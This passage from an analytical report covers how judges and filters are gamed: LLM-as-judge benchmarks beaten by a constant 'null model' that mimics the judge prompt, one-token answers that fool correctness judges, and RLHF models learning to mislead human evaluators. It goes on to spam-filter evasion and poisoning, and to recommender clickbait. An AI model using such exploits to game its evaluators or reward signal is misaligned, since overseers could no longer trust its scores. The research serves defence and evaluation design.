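Developers have also tried to correct a judge's verdicts for known biases. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, estimates how much response length affects the verdicts and removes that effect. Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that this correction gave little protection. They submitted a *null model*, a program that returns the same text whatever the question. Its length-corrected win rate was 86.5 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified genuine model.

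Constant texts that merely praised themselves won less than 1 per cent of the time. The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so the judge confused it with the real question and responses. The researchers improved it by repeatedly making random changes to its opening and keeping those that made GPT-4 more likely to prefer it. They used questions from another dataset, but the resulting text also worked on AlpacaEval's questions. The null model's win rate was 76.9 per cent before length correction, which raised it because the text was short. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, whose judge writes its own answer first.

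A follow-up, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), found that judges checking for correctness could accept near-empty answers. GPT-4o accepted a lone colon up to 35 per cent of the time, and some large open models accepted the words "Thought process:" in 60 to 90 per cent of cases. Retraining a judge on such answers brought its false-positive rate close to zero.

Correcting for style, like correcting for length, removes only the average effect of features someone has thought to measure. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) found style correction largely ineffective against responses whose style had been optimised for the judge. Such corrections can also distort ordinary selection. When Landesberg adjusted scores for length, recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points on average, partly because the adjustment broke ties, but the judges ranked pairs correctly less often.

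Null models are still useful as a test. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has its judges mark the official solution to each case, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If either of the last two scores well, something is wrong with the judge. This test catches crude exploits but would not detect the convincing arithmetic errors in Zhou's study.

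### Can any safeguard be optimised against?

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about search systems, argues that no safeguard inside a judge can last. A judge may agree with people when its makers first test it. Developers then build the same judge, or a similar one, into their systems to rank results or choose training data. Later evaluations favour systems that resemble the judge, whether or not people find them more useful. Panels of judges and varied prompts don't prevent this, because developers can build those in too. It concludes that only human judgement stays outside this process.

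According to the essay, systems built with a judge often do improve by human standards, but the judge can no longer measure the improvement. In the essay's extreme example, the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results from one search program. That program then gets a perfect score, however bad its results are.

Zhou's panel and the reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' study fit the argument, because training against these apparently stronger judges produced outputs that also fooled judges not used in training. But some safeguards have held up. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that a judge retrained on known exploits withstood both RL and a new search for exploits. Zhou's rule of committing first also remained effective when it was used as the reward. A generator can optimise against that rule, but when the judge can solve the problem, the easiest way to match its answer is to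 be right. Optimisation is harmful when there is an easier way to score well, as in Gozel's duration task.

Human judgement is sometimes unreliable, and there are other sources of outside evidence. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues in which language models learned through RLHF to mislead human evaluators. Zhou's official solutions and Gozel's hidden tests exposed errors without anyone judging individual answers. These checks stayed independent because their results never affected which outputs were selected.

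## Spam filters and mass senders

A developer who finds that a judge fails on large pools of candidates can generate fewer, but the operator of a spam filter can't control how many messages are written. The senders decide that, and they profit from the filter's mistakes while paying almost nothing for each extra message.

A spam filter is a threshold filter that usually scores how much a message resembles spam, so it accepts messages that score below the threshold. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, explains why operators have to be careful not to block too much. An unwanted advertisement is a slight irritation, but a blocked message may be important, and users who lose one may start checking the spam folder, which defeats the purpose of the filter.

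The share of spam also keeps changing. Fawcett combined one person's spam from 2002 with another's legitimate mail and estimated that spam made up between 67 and 99 per cent of the mail each week. Even if the filter's error rates stay the same, a larger share of spam in the incoming mail means a larger share in the inbox.

### How a word-based filter scores a message

The filter learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. For each word, it compares how often the word appears in the two groups. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and "prize" appears in 20 per cent of spam but only 1 per cent of legitimate messages. The word then multiplies the odds of spam by 20. If "claim" appears in 10 per cent of spam and 2 per cent of legitimate messages, it multiplies the odds by 5. "Meeting" and "draft" are each ten times as common in legitimate mail, so each divides the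 odds by 10. In general,

odds of spam = (share of spam / share of legitimate mail) × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

Suppose the filter blocks any message with at least a 90 per cent probability of being spam.

| Words in the message | Odds of spam | Probability of spam | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize, claim | 100 to 1 | 99% | Blocked |
| prize, claim, meeting | 10 to 1 | 91% | Blocked |
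| prize, claim, meeting, draft | 1 to 1 | 50% | Accepted |

The third message still offers a prize, but two harmless words have got it past the filter. The filter's method is called naive Bayes because it treats words as if they occurred independently. Programs usually add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, which gives each word a weight that is positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail.

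The programmer Paul Graham pointed out that senders can get past such a filter only by adding words typical of legitimate mail or using fewer words typical of spam. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), he reported that senders were trying both, but that his filter still caught over 99.7 per cent of spam.

### Blind variation and feedback

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested what a sender can achieve by adding random words to spam. They started with one short advertisement that two free filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, already classified as spam. For each of seven amounts of added text, from 10 to 400 words, they made 1,000 variants with random words from a dictionary and 1,000 with random common English words.

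CRM114 let none of the 14,000 variants through. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", accepted some as legitimate. The table shows how many of each 1,000 variants it accepted.

| Words added | Dictionary words | Common words | Common words, after training on the original advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 | 735 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

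Making many variants of the same kind often gained the sender very little, because the choice and number of added words mattered much more than luck. With 50 common words added, all 1,000 variants failed, and with 200, all succeeded. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped the filter only a little, because the added words still counted in the message's favour.

CRM114's perfect record doesn't prove that it would stop a mass mailing. If it accepted one variant in 5,000, there would still be a 6 per cent chance that all 14,000 attempts would fail, and about 200 of every million messages would reach people's inboxes. The experiment also used only one advertisement, and the two filters were trained differently, so it can't establish why one resisted better.

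A sender who learns which messages got through a filter can use that feedback to choose what to send next. John Graham-Cumming, who tested two ways of getting past a filter in 2004, called attempts without feedback *passive* and attempts with feedback *active*. In Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), he recalls that one of his methods failed and the other worked but was impractical. He also noticed that companies' views on such methods seemed to depend on what they sold. Those selling other kinds of filter said the methods worked against Bayesian filters, while a company selling a Bayesian filter said they didn't.

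Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much feedback helps spammers. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They then estimated how many words spammers would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

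| How the sender chooses words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From public collections of text, best result | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| With feedback, short search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| With feedback, long search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Random dictionary words are missing from the table because adding them made both filters more likely to classify a message as spam. So much spam already contained random words that an unusual word had become evidence of spam. Informed guesses about which words to add worked much better, even without feedback.

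Feedback let the sender keep the words that worked and combine them, much as a search that copies its best outputs can build up an exploit in steps. The long search required tens of thousands of test messages, which is a small number compared with a large mailing. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 tests would be reasonable for a sender trying to get 10 million messages through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A filter shared by many people is therefore a more attractive target than one trained separately by each person.

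On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes, but senders needed fewer added words to fool it in both searches with feedback. It gave some words very large weights, which made it more accurate but also easier to exploit. When the researchers trained it to use smaller weights, senders needed 60 to 100 per cent more words, though still fewer than for naive Bayes.

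Lowd and Meek doubted that an operator could make feedback useless by giving some wrong verdicts at random, because a sender can repeat each test. If one verdict in ten were wrong, the majority verdict from five repeats would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The random errors would also affect everyone's mail.

Newer filters have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) used one neural network's scores to choose which words to change in a collection of emails. The most damaging test replaced those words with a symbol that the filters didn't recognise, which could also make a message hard to read. That network's accuracy fell from 98.6 to 55.4 per cent, close to guessing. The same kind of change reduced the accuracy of two other networks only to 81 and 89 per cent. Replacing words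 with synonyms lowered the first network's accuracy only to 96.3 per cent, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym.

### Retraining and poisoned training data

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They altered spam messages by adding words found with feedback, retrained the filters on some of these messages and tested them on others. Before retraining, the added words made the naive Bayes filter block 63 to 87 per cent less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99 per cent less. After retraining, both filters blocked at least 99.8 per cent as much spam as they had before the attack.

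The test favoured the filters because the simulated sender kept using the same word lists instead of searching for new ones. The researchers also used the test data to decide how much weight to give the new training messages. They "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than senders can find new words. If a sender needs a day to find a list and retraining makes that list useless, the sender has six days to use it when the filter is retrained weekly and almost no time when it is retrained daily.

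Retraining also lets senders influence what the filter learns. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) added 101 spam messages full of ordinary vocabulary to 10,000 training messages for SpamBayes. The added messages were correctly labelled as spam, which raised the spam scores of the ordinary words in them. They made up about 1 per cent of the training set, and the filter trained on it misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. A user may well turn off such a filter, which lets all the spam through.

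The figure of 1 per cent understates the size of the attack, because the added messages were very long. When they made up 2 per cent of the training set, they contained over six times as many words as all the original messages combined. Limiting the influence of very long messages might have weakened this version of the attack.

A smaller attack can target one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In tests on 20 legitimate messages, attackers who could guess only 30 per cent of the words in each message changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the messages. This required 300 attack messages in the training data.

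Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The first trained small filters with and without each new message, then rejected the message if it caused too many errors on other mail. It caught every message in the vocabulary attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't detect attacks aimed at one expected message, because the damage would appear only when that message arrived.

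The second defence moved the filter's thresholds to match the new scores. This would work perfectly if poisoning raised every score by the same amount. In practice, the filter stopped classifying legitimate messages as spam. But even when attack messages made up only 1 per cent of the training set, it marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would still have had to sort through the spam themselves.

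### Filters that ignore signs of legitimate mail

An operator can prevent added words from lowering a message's spam score by giving no word a negative weight. The filter then classifies a message as legitimate unless it finds enough signs of spam. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this *one-directional* design on two public collections of email, from 2006 and 2007.

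The researchers assumed that the sender knew every weight in the filter. Adding seven words to each message in the 2006 collection, or four in the 2007 collection, then got all the spam past an ordinary filter. The same approach could not get any more spam past the one-directional filter, but that filter was less accurate when nobody was attacking it.

| | 2006: ordinary | 2006: one-directional | 2007: ordinary | 2007: one-directional |
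|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without added words | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Spam caught without added words | 99.3% | 82.0% | 99.9% | 94.0% |
| Spam caught with added words | 0% | 82.0% | 0% | 94.0% |

Which filter catches more spam depends on how many senders use the attack. On the 2006 figures, the one-directional filter catches more once over about 17 per cent of spam contains the added words. On the 2007 figures, the threshold is about 6 per cent. This calculation leaves out the harm of blocking legitimate mail, which was greater with the one-directional filter. In the 2006 collection, about 9 per cent of the messages it blocked were legitimate, compared with 3 per cent for the ordinary filter.

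Fleshman and colleagues suggest using the ordinary filter most of the time and switching to the one-directional filter during an attack. The operator would then need a reliable way to recognise an attack. Senders could also still use Graham's other method, removing the words that look like spam. That used to require rewriting the message by hand, but a language model can now do it quickly.

### Machine-written spam and hidden text

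By April 2025, at least 51 per cent of the spam in a large collection was machine-written, according to *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, analysed unwanted and malicious messages from February 2022 onwards. They had no record of who or what wrote each message, so they used programs that detect machine-written text. Messages sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were almost certainly written by people, so the researchers used them to measure how often the programs mistook human writing for a machine's.

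The share was much lower, at 14 per cent, for business email compromise, in which a sender typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. Machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but conveyed about as much urgency. Senders seemed to be using language models mainly to improve their writing, without changing the fraud itself.

Some machine-written messages were reworded versions of each other. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) compares this with A/B testing, in which marketers send different versions of an advertisement to find out which works best. The comparison holds only if the senders learn from the results, and a sender with no feedback could produce the same set of messages. The difference matters because random variation had much less effect than feedback in the earlier experiments.

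The 51 per cent figure also describes only spam that Barracuda detected. If its filters caught 99 per cent of human-written spam but only 90 per cent of machine-written spam, machine-written messages would make up 53 per cent of all spam sent but 92 per cent of the spam that reached inboxes. If the detection rates were reversed, they would make up only 9 per cent of the spam in inboxes. Data from caught spam can therefore give a fair estimate of what senders produce, but they are almost no help in estimating what gets through.

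Shein's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, who co-wrote the study, was not concerned about the increase as long as machine-written spam remained text-based. But text-based spam can include text that the filter reads and the recipient cannot see. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes a fake shopping rewards campaign that hid harmless text in its messages this way. The filter might judge the hidden text together with the visible offer, as in the example with "meeting" and "draft". A language model used as a filter can be misled in the same way, and another language model can write different hidden text for every message.

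Barracuda says it detected more than a million of these messages between April and mid-July 2026. The OECD's entry *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* reports this as a million messages that evaded AI filters. The original figure counts detections, so it doesn't show how many messages got through or how often they did so because of the hidden text.

An independent report from the same month, *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment* (Kopriva, 2026), describes a fraudulent attachment that was about 97 per cent meaningless filler. Kopriva thinks the filler was probably meant to make an AI scanner run out of time or skip the file, but calls this informed speculation. An email security system had caught the message anyway.

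Barracuda, which sells email filters, recommends comparing what the user sees with the message's underlying contents. If the filter scores only the visible text, a sender who adds harmless words has to show them to the reader, and they may distract from the offer or make it less convincing. Lowd and Meek warned in 2005 that a language model could turn a list of such words into natural sentences, so visible padding may soon stop looking suspicious.

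### Raising the cost of sending

Filters can also use information that is harder to fake than wording, such as a sender's reputation, which depends on the past behaviour of an account or web domain. A sender who loses a good reputation must build or steal another. Email authentication helps by confirming which domain sent a message, but it can't confirm that the sender is honest.

Senders in the 2026 shopping campaign used hijacked websites and lookalike domains with valid authentication. About 34 per cent of firms experience at least one account takeover a month, according to MSP Channel's *Barracuda Networks highlights rising email threats in 2026 report*. These findings show that reputation can be stolen, but they don't measure the amount of spam that reputation checks prevent. Even an imperfect check can help if stealing a trusted account takes much more effort than rewriting a message.

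A small charge per message would affect mass senders far more than ordinary users. Suppose one spam message in a million leads to a sale that earns the sender $50. Each message then earns 0.005 cents on average, so a charge of 0.01 cents would make the mailing unprofitable. Someone who sends 30 messages a day would pay about a dollar a year.

The 2005 proposal *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification* would charge bulk senders only if they fail to label their advertisements correctly. Honest mass mailings would remain free, and recipients could filter out advertisements that didn't interest them. The proposal describes how the system could work, but it isn't evidence that the charge reduces spam.

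A system could instead require a computer to complete a calculation before sending each message. If the calculation took ten seconds, one processor could send at most 8,640 messages a day, while someone writing an ordinary email would hardly notice the delay. But Wittel and Wu note that spammers can send mail through other people's infected computers. Those computers would then do most of the extra work at their owners' expense, and a spammer who controlled 10,000 of them could still send over 86 million messages a day. Charging money for each message has a similar weakness if senders can bill stolen accounts.

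Cutting off a spam seller's payment service would reduce the profit from every version of an advertisement, including those that get past filters. A sender can reword an advertisement in seconds, but a seller who loses the bank or card processor that handles customers' payments has to find another one willing to do business. This approach would do much less against phishing, because phishers steal passwords instead of selling a product.

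Phishing groups can also depend on shared services. In early March 2026, Microsoft disrupted the infrastructure of one such service, Tycoon2FA. By June, messages linked to it had fallen to 1.2 million a month, 92 per cent below the average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026).

Microsoft attributes the whole decline to its operation, but its monthly figures imply the volume had already fallen to about 8.7 million in February, before the operation began. Measured from February, the decline was 86 per cent. Most of it came in May, two months after the disruption started, so other causes may have contributed. Some of the service's customers may also have switched to a competitor, in which case total phishing would have fallen by less.

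## Recommender systems and the people who supply them

A social media feed has room for only a few posts at a time, whereas a spam filter can deliver every message that passes. The platform chooses posts with a *recommender system*, which predicts how a viewer will respond to each candidate and puts those with the highest predicted response at the top. The people who make the posts can easily see which ones did well, and many earn a living by making more like them.

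### How a feed chooses

Recommenders mostly predict *engagement*, which is anything a viewer does that the platform can record. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds, including retweets, replies and whether someone would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). YouTube's system makes a new ranking whenever someone opens the app. It collects candidate videos and then orders them using the viewer's history, the time of day and the device, according to remarks by Beaupré, a YouTube director, reported by PPC Land.

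Recommender systems select the top-scoring items from a huge pool. YouTube has billions of videos, so if a homepage shows 20 out of two billion, the system has kept one in 100 million. A kind of video that the system overrates can fill much of a homepage even if it is very rare on the site.

But the judge keeps changing. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube reports that its system learns every day from more than 80 billion signals, such as clicks and likes. Many of these signals result from the system's own earlier choices. Suppose viewers click on two styles of video at the same rate, one time in ten, but the system shows the first style 900 times and the second 100 times, so the first gets 90 clicks and the second gets 10. If the system only counts clicks, it will treat the first style as nine times as popular and show it even more. It can avoid this error by dividing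 clicks by showings, which rates the two styles equally.

Retraining can make a recommender's predictions more accurate, but it can't fix a badly chosen objective. If a misleading headline gets many clicks, a system trained to predict clicks will learn to predict them accurately and keep showing the headline, so the exploit still works. Platforms retrain their models constantly but change what the models predict much less often, which gives creators time to adapt.

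### A model of clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, work out what creators would make if they adapted fully. In their model, a post can contain substance, which viewers like but which is expensive to produce, and clickbait, which is cheap but annoys them. Call the amounts q and b. In a simple case with two creators,

engagement = q + b

benefit to the viewer = q − b + 1

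cost to the creator = q + γb

The 1 is the benefit to the viewer of a post made with no effort, and γ is the effort clickbait takes relative to substance. The platform shows the more engaging of the two posts, but leaves out any post with a negative benefit because viewers would ignore it. The creator whose post appears earns 1.

Suppose clickbait takes no effort to add, so γ = 0. Each creator then adds as much as viewers will tolerate, which is b = q + 1. To get any more engagement, a creator has to add substance, which raises the amount of clickbait viewers will tolerate.

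If one creator always chose the same q, the other could beat it by adding slightly more. The outcome is therefore stable only when both choose q uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A post with substance q costs q and wins with probability q, so every choice breaks even and neither creator can gain by changing strategy. The winning post has the higher of the two values of q, which averages two thirds.

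The table gives the averages for the post that viewers see, with the same calculation for other cases.

| Ranking rule | Substance | Clickbait | Engagement | Benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, clickbait free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, clickbait half the price of substance | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Substance alone | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

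When clickbait takes creators no effort, ranking by engagement gets them to supply as much substance as ranking by substance does, but the clickbait cancels out the whole benefit to viewers. Viewers would be better off with random posts that nobody worked on, as long as such posts are worth something. If they were worth nothing, viewers would get no benefit from either random selection or ranking by engagement.

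Making clickbait more expensive reduces the average substance from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators spend money on clickbait instead of substance. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve the quality of what people consume by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would no longer have to work them out. In this example, however, more expensive clickbait leaves viewers slightly better off, because some posts contain less of it than they would tolerate. The case for publishing the formula therefore depends on whether the aim is more substance or more benefit to viewers.

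In the full model, viewers also differ in how much clickbait they tolerate. If they form many distinct groups, a creator can realistically win over only one, and so has little reason to invest much in substance. Ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by substance, even though it picks the most engaging post from any given set. A platform could easily miss this effect in an ordinary experiment that tries a new ranking on half its viewers, because both halves would still see posts from the same creators.

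The model assumes that viewers can tell what a post is worth before they open it, which leaves out much of what makes real clickbait work. It also predicts that posts with more clickbait will have more substance. The researchers tested this on tweets from Milli and colleagues' study, using anger as a proxy for clickbait and the number of likes as a proxy for substance. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. It is also poor evidence, because a tweet can get likes for being angry.

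#### Other ways creators adapt

Creators also decide whom to write for, and *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022) examines when they specialise. Suppose two equally large audiences care about unrelated features of a post, and a post that scores x with one and y with the other costs (x² + y²)^(β/2) to make. Scoring equally well with both audiences costs 2^(β/2) times as much as reaching the same score with one, but it reaches twice as many people. General posts are therefore the better investment if β is below 2, and specialised posts are better if it is above 2. This means creators have more reason to specialise when the cost of improving a post rises quickly.

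Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) find in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* that the variety of what creators make depends strongly on how much the algorithm explores by showing items whose appeal is still uncertain. They suggest using models of creators' behaviour to check what a ranking algorithm would reward before a platform introduces it. Such a check could catch problems that a test on existing posts would miss, but only if real creators behave roughly as the model assumes.

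Poor recommendations can occur even when the judge is accurate. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that earns money from advertising and uses exposure to encourage creators. In this model, the platform does best by sometimes recommending posts that viewers would rather not see, even when it knows exactly what those posts are worth, because creators produce more when they get exposure.

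### An audit of Twitter's ranking

These models describe incentives. To see what an engagement ranking selects, Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

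The table shows how the tweets chosen by the algorithm differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
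| Reader wants to see such tweets: political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than with a chronological feed. Yet people valued the tweets it selected only slightly more overall, and they valued the political ones less. Among political tweets, the ranking amplified anger far more than any other emotion, with a difference of 0.75 standard deviations.

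The researchers then simulated a feed with a different objective, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's feed did, but about as much towards the other side. A version that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

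Platforms have far more than 20 candidates per person, so ranking by people's wishes might work differently in practice. About half of the candidates in the study were in the pool only because Twitter's algorithm had picked them. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

The audit also can't measure how the ranking changes what people write. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed would contain those tweets too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's effect. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Guess and colleagues that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. That study couldn't measure changes in what people post either, because everyone else still posted under the old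 ranking.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Cases where platforms changed what their recommenders optimize give some idea of how suppliers respond, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations aimed to increase views, which rewarded suggestive or misleading thumbnails. YouTube later gave the example of someone looking for Wimbledon highlights who keeps clicking on videos that turn out to show a fan talking in a bedroom, with each click counted as a success.

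In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube announced that it would instead favour videos that led people to watch for longer, both during the video and afterwards. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent. YouTube reported that total viewing time rose at once, but Softpedia reported in *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* that total time on the site had fallen, while the average time spent on each video rose from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. If views fell by 20 per cent over the same period, total viewing time would have fallen by about 7 per cent. The two reports may cover different periods, so we can't tell from them whether people watched more.

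Creators had already begun to adapt, some by making their videos shorter so that more people would finish them, and others by making them longer to increase watch time. YouTube warned that neither change would necessarily help, because the system rewarded a video's contribution to the whole viewing session. It advised creators to make videos that people want to watch, and promised them more detailed figures on watch time, which can help someone make either a better video or just a longer one.

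Watch time was also an imperfect objective, since people can spend hours on videos they later regret watching. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five. A machine learning model predicts ratings for everyone who didn't answer. YouTube tests the model on ratings kept out of training, but a model that is accurate on average could still make errors on the videos with the highest predicted ratings.

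People can also give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore trains other models on human judgements of accuracy and harm, and uses them to demote what it calls borderline videos. It reports that this led to a 70 per cent drop in the United States in viewing of borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to. Demoting tabloid-style videos also raised total watch time by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, compared with not limiting them. YouTube offers this as evidence that better recommendations need not reduce engagement, but it doesn't describe how it made the comparison.

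### Facebook rewards conversation

Facebook made a different change in January 2018, announcing in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that its News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family. Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, warned publishers that posts without comments or reactions could lose the most reach, and said Facebook would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. A Facebook representative then advised newsrooms to start conversations and make as much video as they could, according to *Advice from Facebook for reaching wider audiences after the latest newsfeed updates*.

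The company called its new objective "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the internal point system that measured it. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with further adjustments for how well people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a post with 1,000 likes and no comments would earn 1,000 points, while one with 100 likes and 50 furious significant comments would earn 1,600.

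Later that year, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best. One BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" received 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. News videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or accept poor results.

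BuzzFeed had an interest in blaming the change, because its traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. Breitbart lost 46 per cent and ABC News 12 per cent. These losses don't show that the ranking favoured anger, since Facebook had set out to show less content from publishers. But Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage. According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

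These accounts are the most direct evidence here that suppliers changed what they made because a ranking changed, but they are the parties' own explanations, with no comparison group. One company found that insults and threats on political Facebook pages in Spain rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but that period followed violent clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the increase.

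Facebook meant the objective to measure the value of conversations, but it mostly measured how many there were. The change still worked by the company's main measures. Comments declined more slowly, and tests in August 2018 showed that it mostly improved the number of daily users. In surveys that summer, however, many users said their feeds had got worse.

Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 staff memo, defends the company by arguing that American political divisions began widening decades before social media, and that divisions have narrowed in some countries where many people use it. Both points weaken the broader accusation that Facebook is to blame for political divisions as a whole, but neither contradicts the Polish party's account of its own posts.

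#### Repairing the objective

Facebook's staff tried to repair the formula. One part of it gave a post extra credit if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this credit for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing it but not to launching it if it noticeably reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure that had caused the problem.

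*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists other internal documents. These describe a test that gave angry reactions less influence, and a plan to stop counting bullying and comments that posts had goaded people into making. Each repair removes an exploit that someone has already noticed, like the rules programmers added to their evaluators after a search found a loophole.

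### Machine-made music

BuzzFeed still had to pay people to write its lists, but a music generator can produce a new song in moments. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French streaming service Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully machine-made tracks a day. On the busiest days, they make up more than half of all new tracks. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in July that they had passed half of daily uploads for the first time.

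Deezer has labelled machine-made music since June 2025 and keeps every track it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It excluded more than 42 million tracks this way between January 2025 and August 2026. Machine-made music gets only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on the service, but this is weak evidence that exclusion works, because new uploads compete with decades of older music and most new songs by people probably get few streams too. A fairer test would compare machine-made tracks with human-made tracks uploaded on the same day, or leave a random sample of machine-made tracks in the recommendations.

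The low share also doesn't mean listeners reject the music. In a blind test commissioned by Deezer, 97 per cent of people couldn't tell two machine-made songs from one human-made song. Labels can therefore give listeners information they can't get by ear, but Deezer's figures don't show whether labels change what people play.

Much of this music isn't made to attract listeners. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of streams of fully machine-made tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts to collect royalties. If that share held when the tracks made up 3 per cent of all streams, genuine listening to them would be under half a per cent of the total. The fraud exploits payment per stream, so it can work even if the recommender never suggests the track.

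Excluding tracks from recommendations does little against this kind of fraud, whereas refusing payment removes the reason for it. Deezer withholds royalties for any manipulated streams it detects, but uploads have kept rising, possibly because the same track can earn money on other services. Deezer's refusal alone would then have little effect on whether the track is worth making. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months. Deletion reduces the number of tracks stored, but uploading a replacement may cost almost nothing. A limit on uploads would have a similar weakness if people could easily open more accounts.

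#### How good is the detector?

All these measures depend on recognising machine-made music. Deezer says it filters out 99.9 per cent of it, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). At 90,000 tracks a day, that would leave about 90 undetected. But Deezer's counts leave out whatever escapes detection. Testing the claim requires tracks of known origin, including some from generators absent from the detector's training data.

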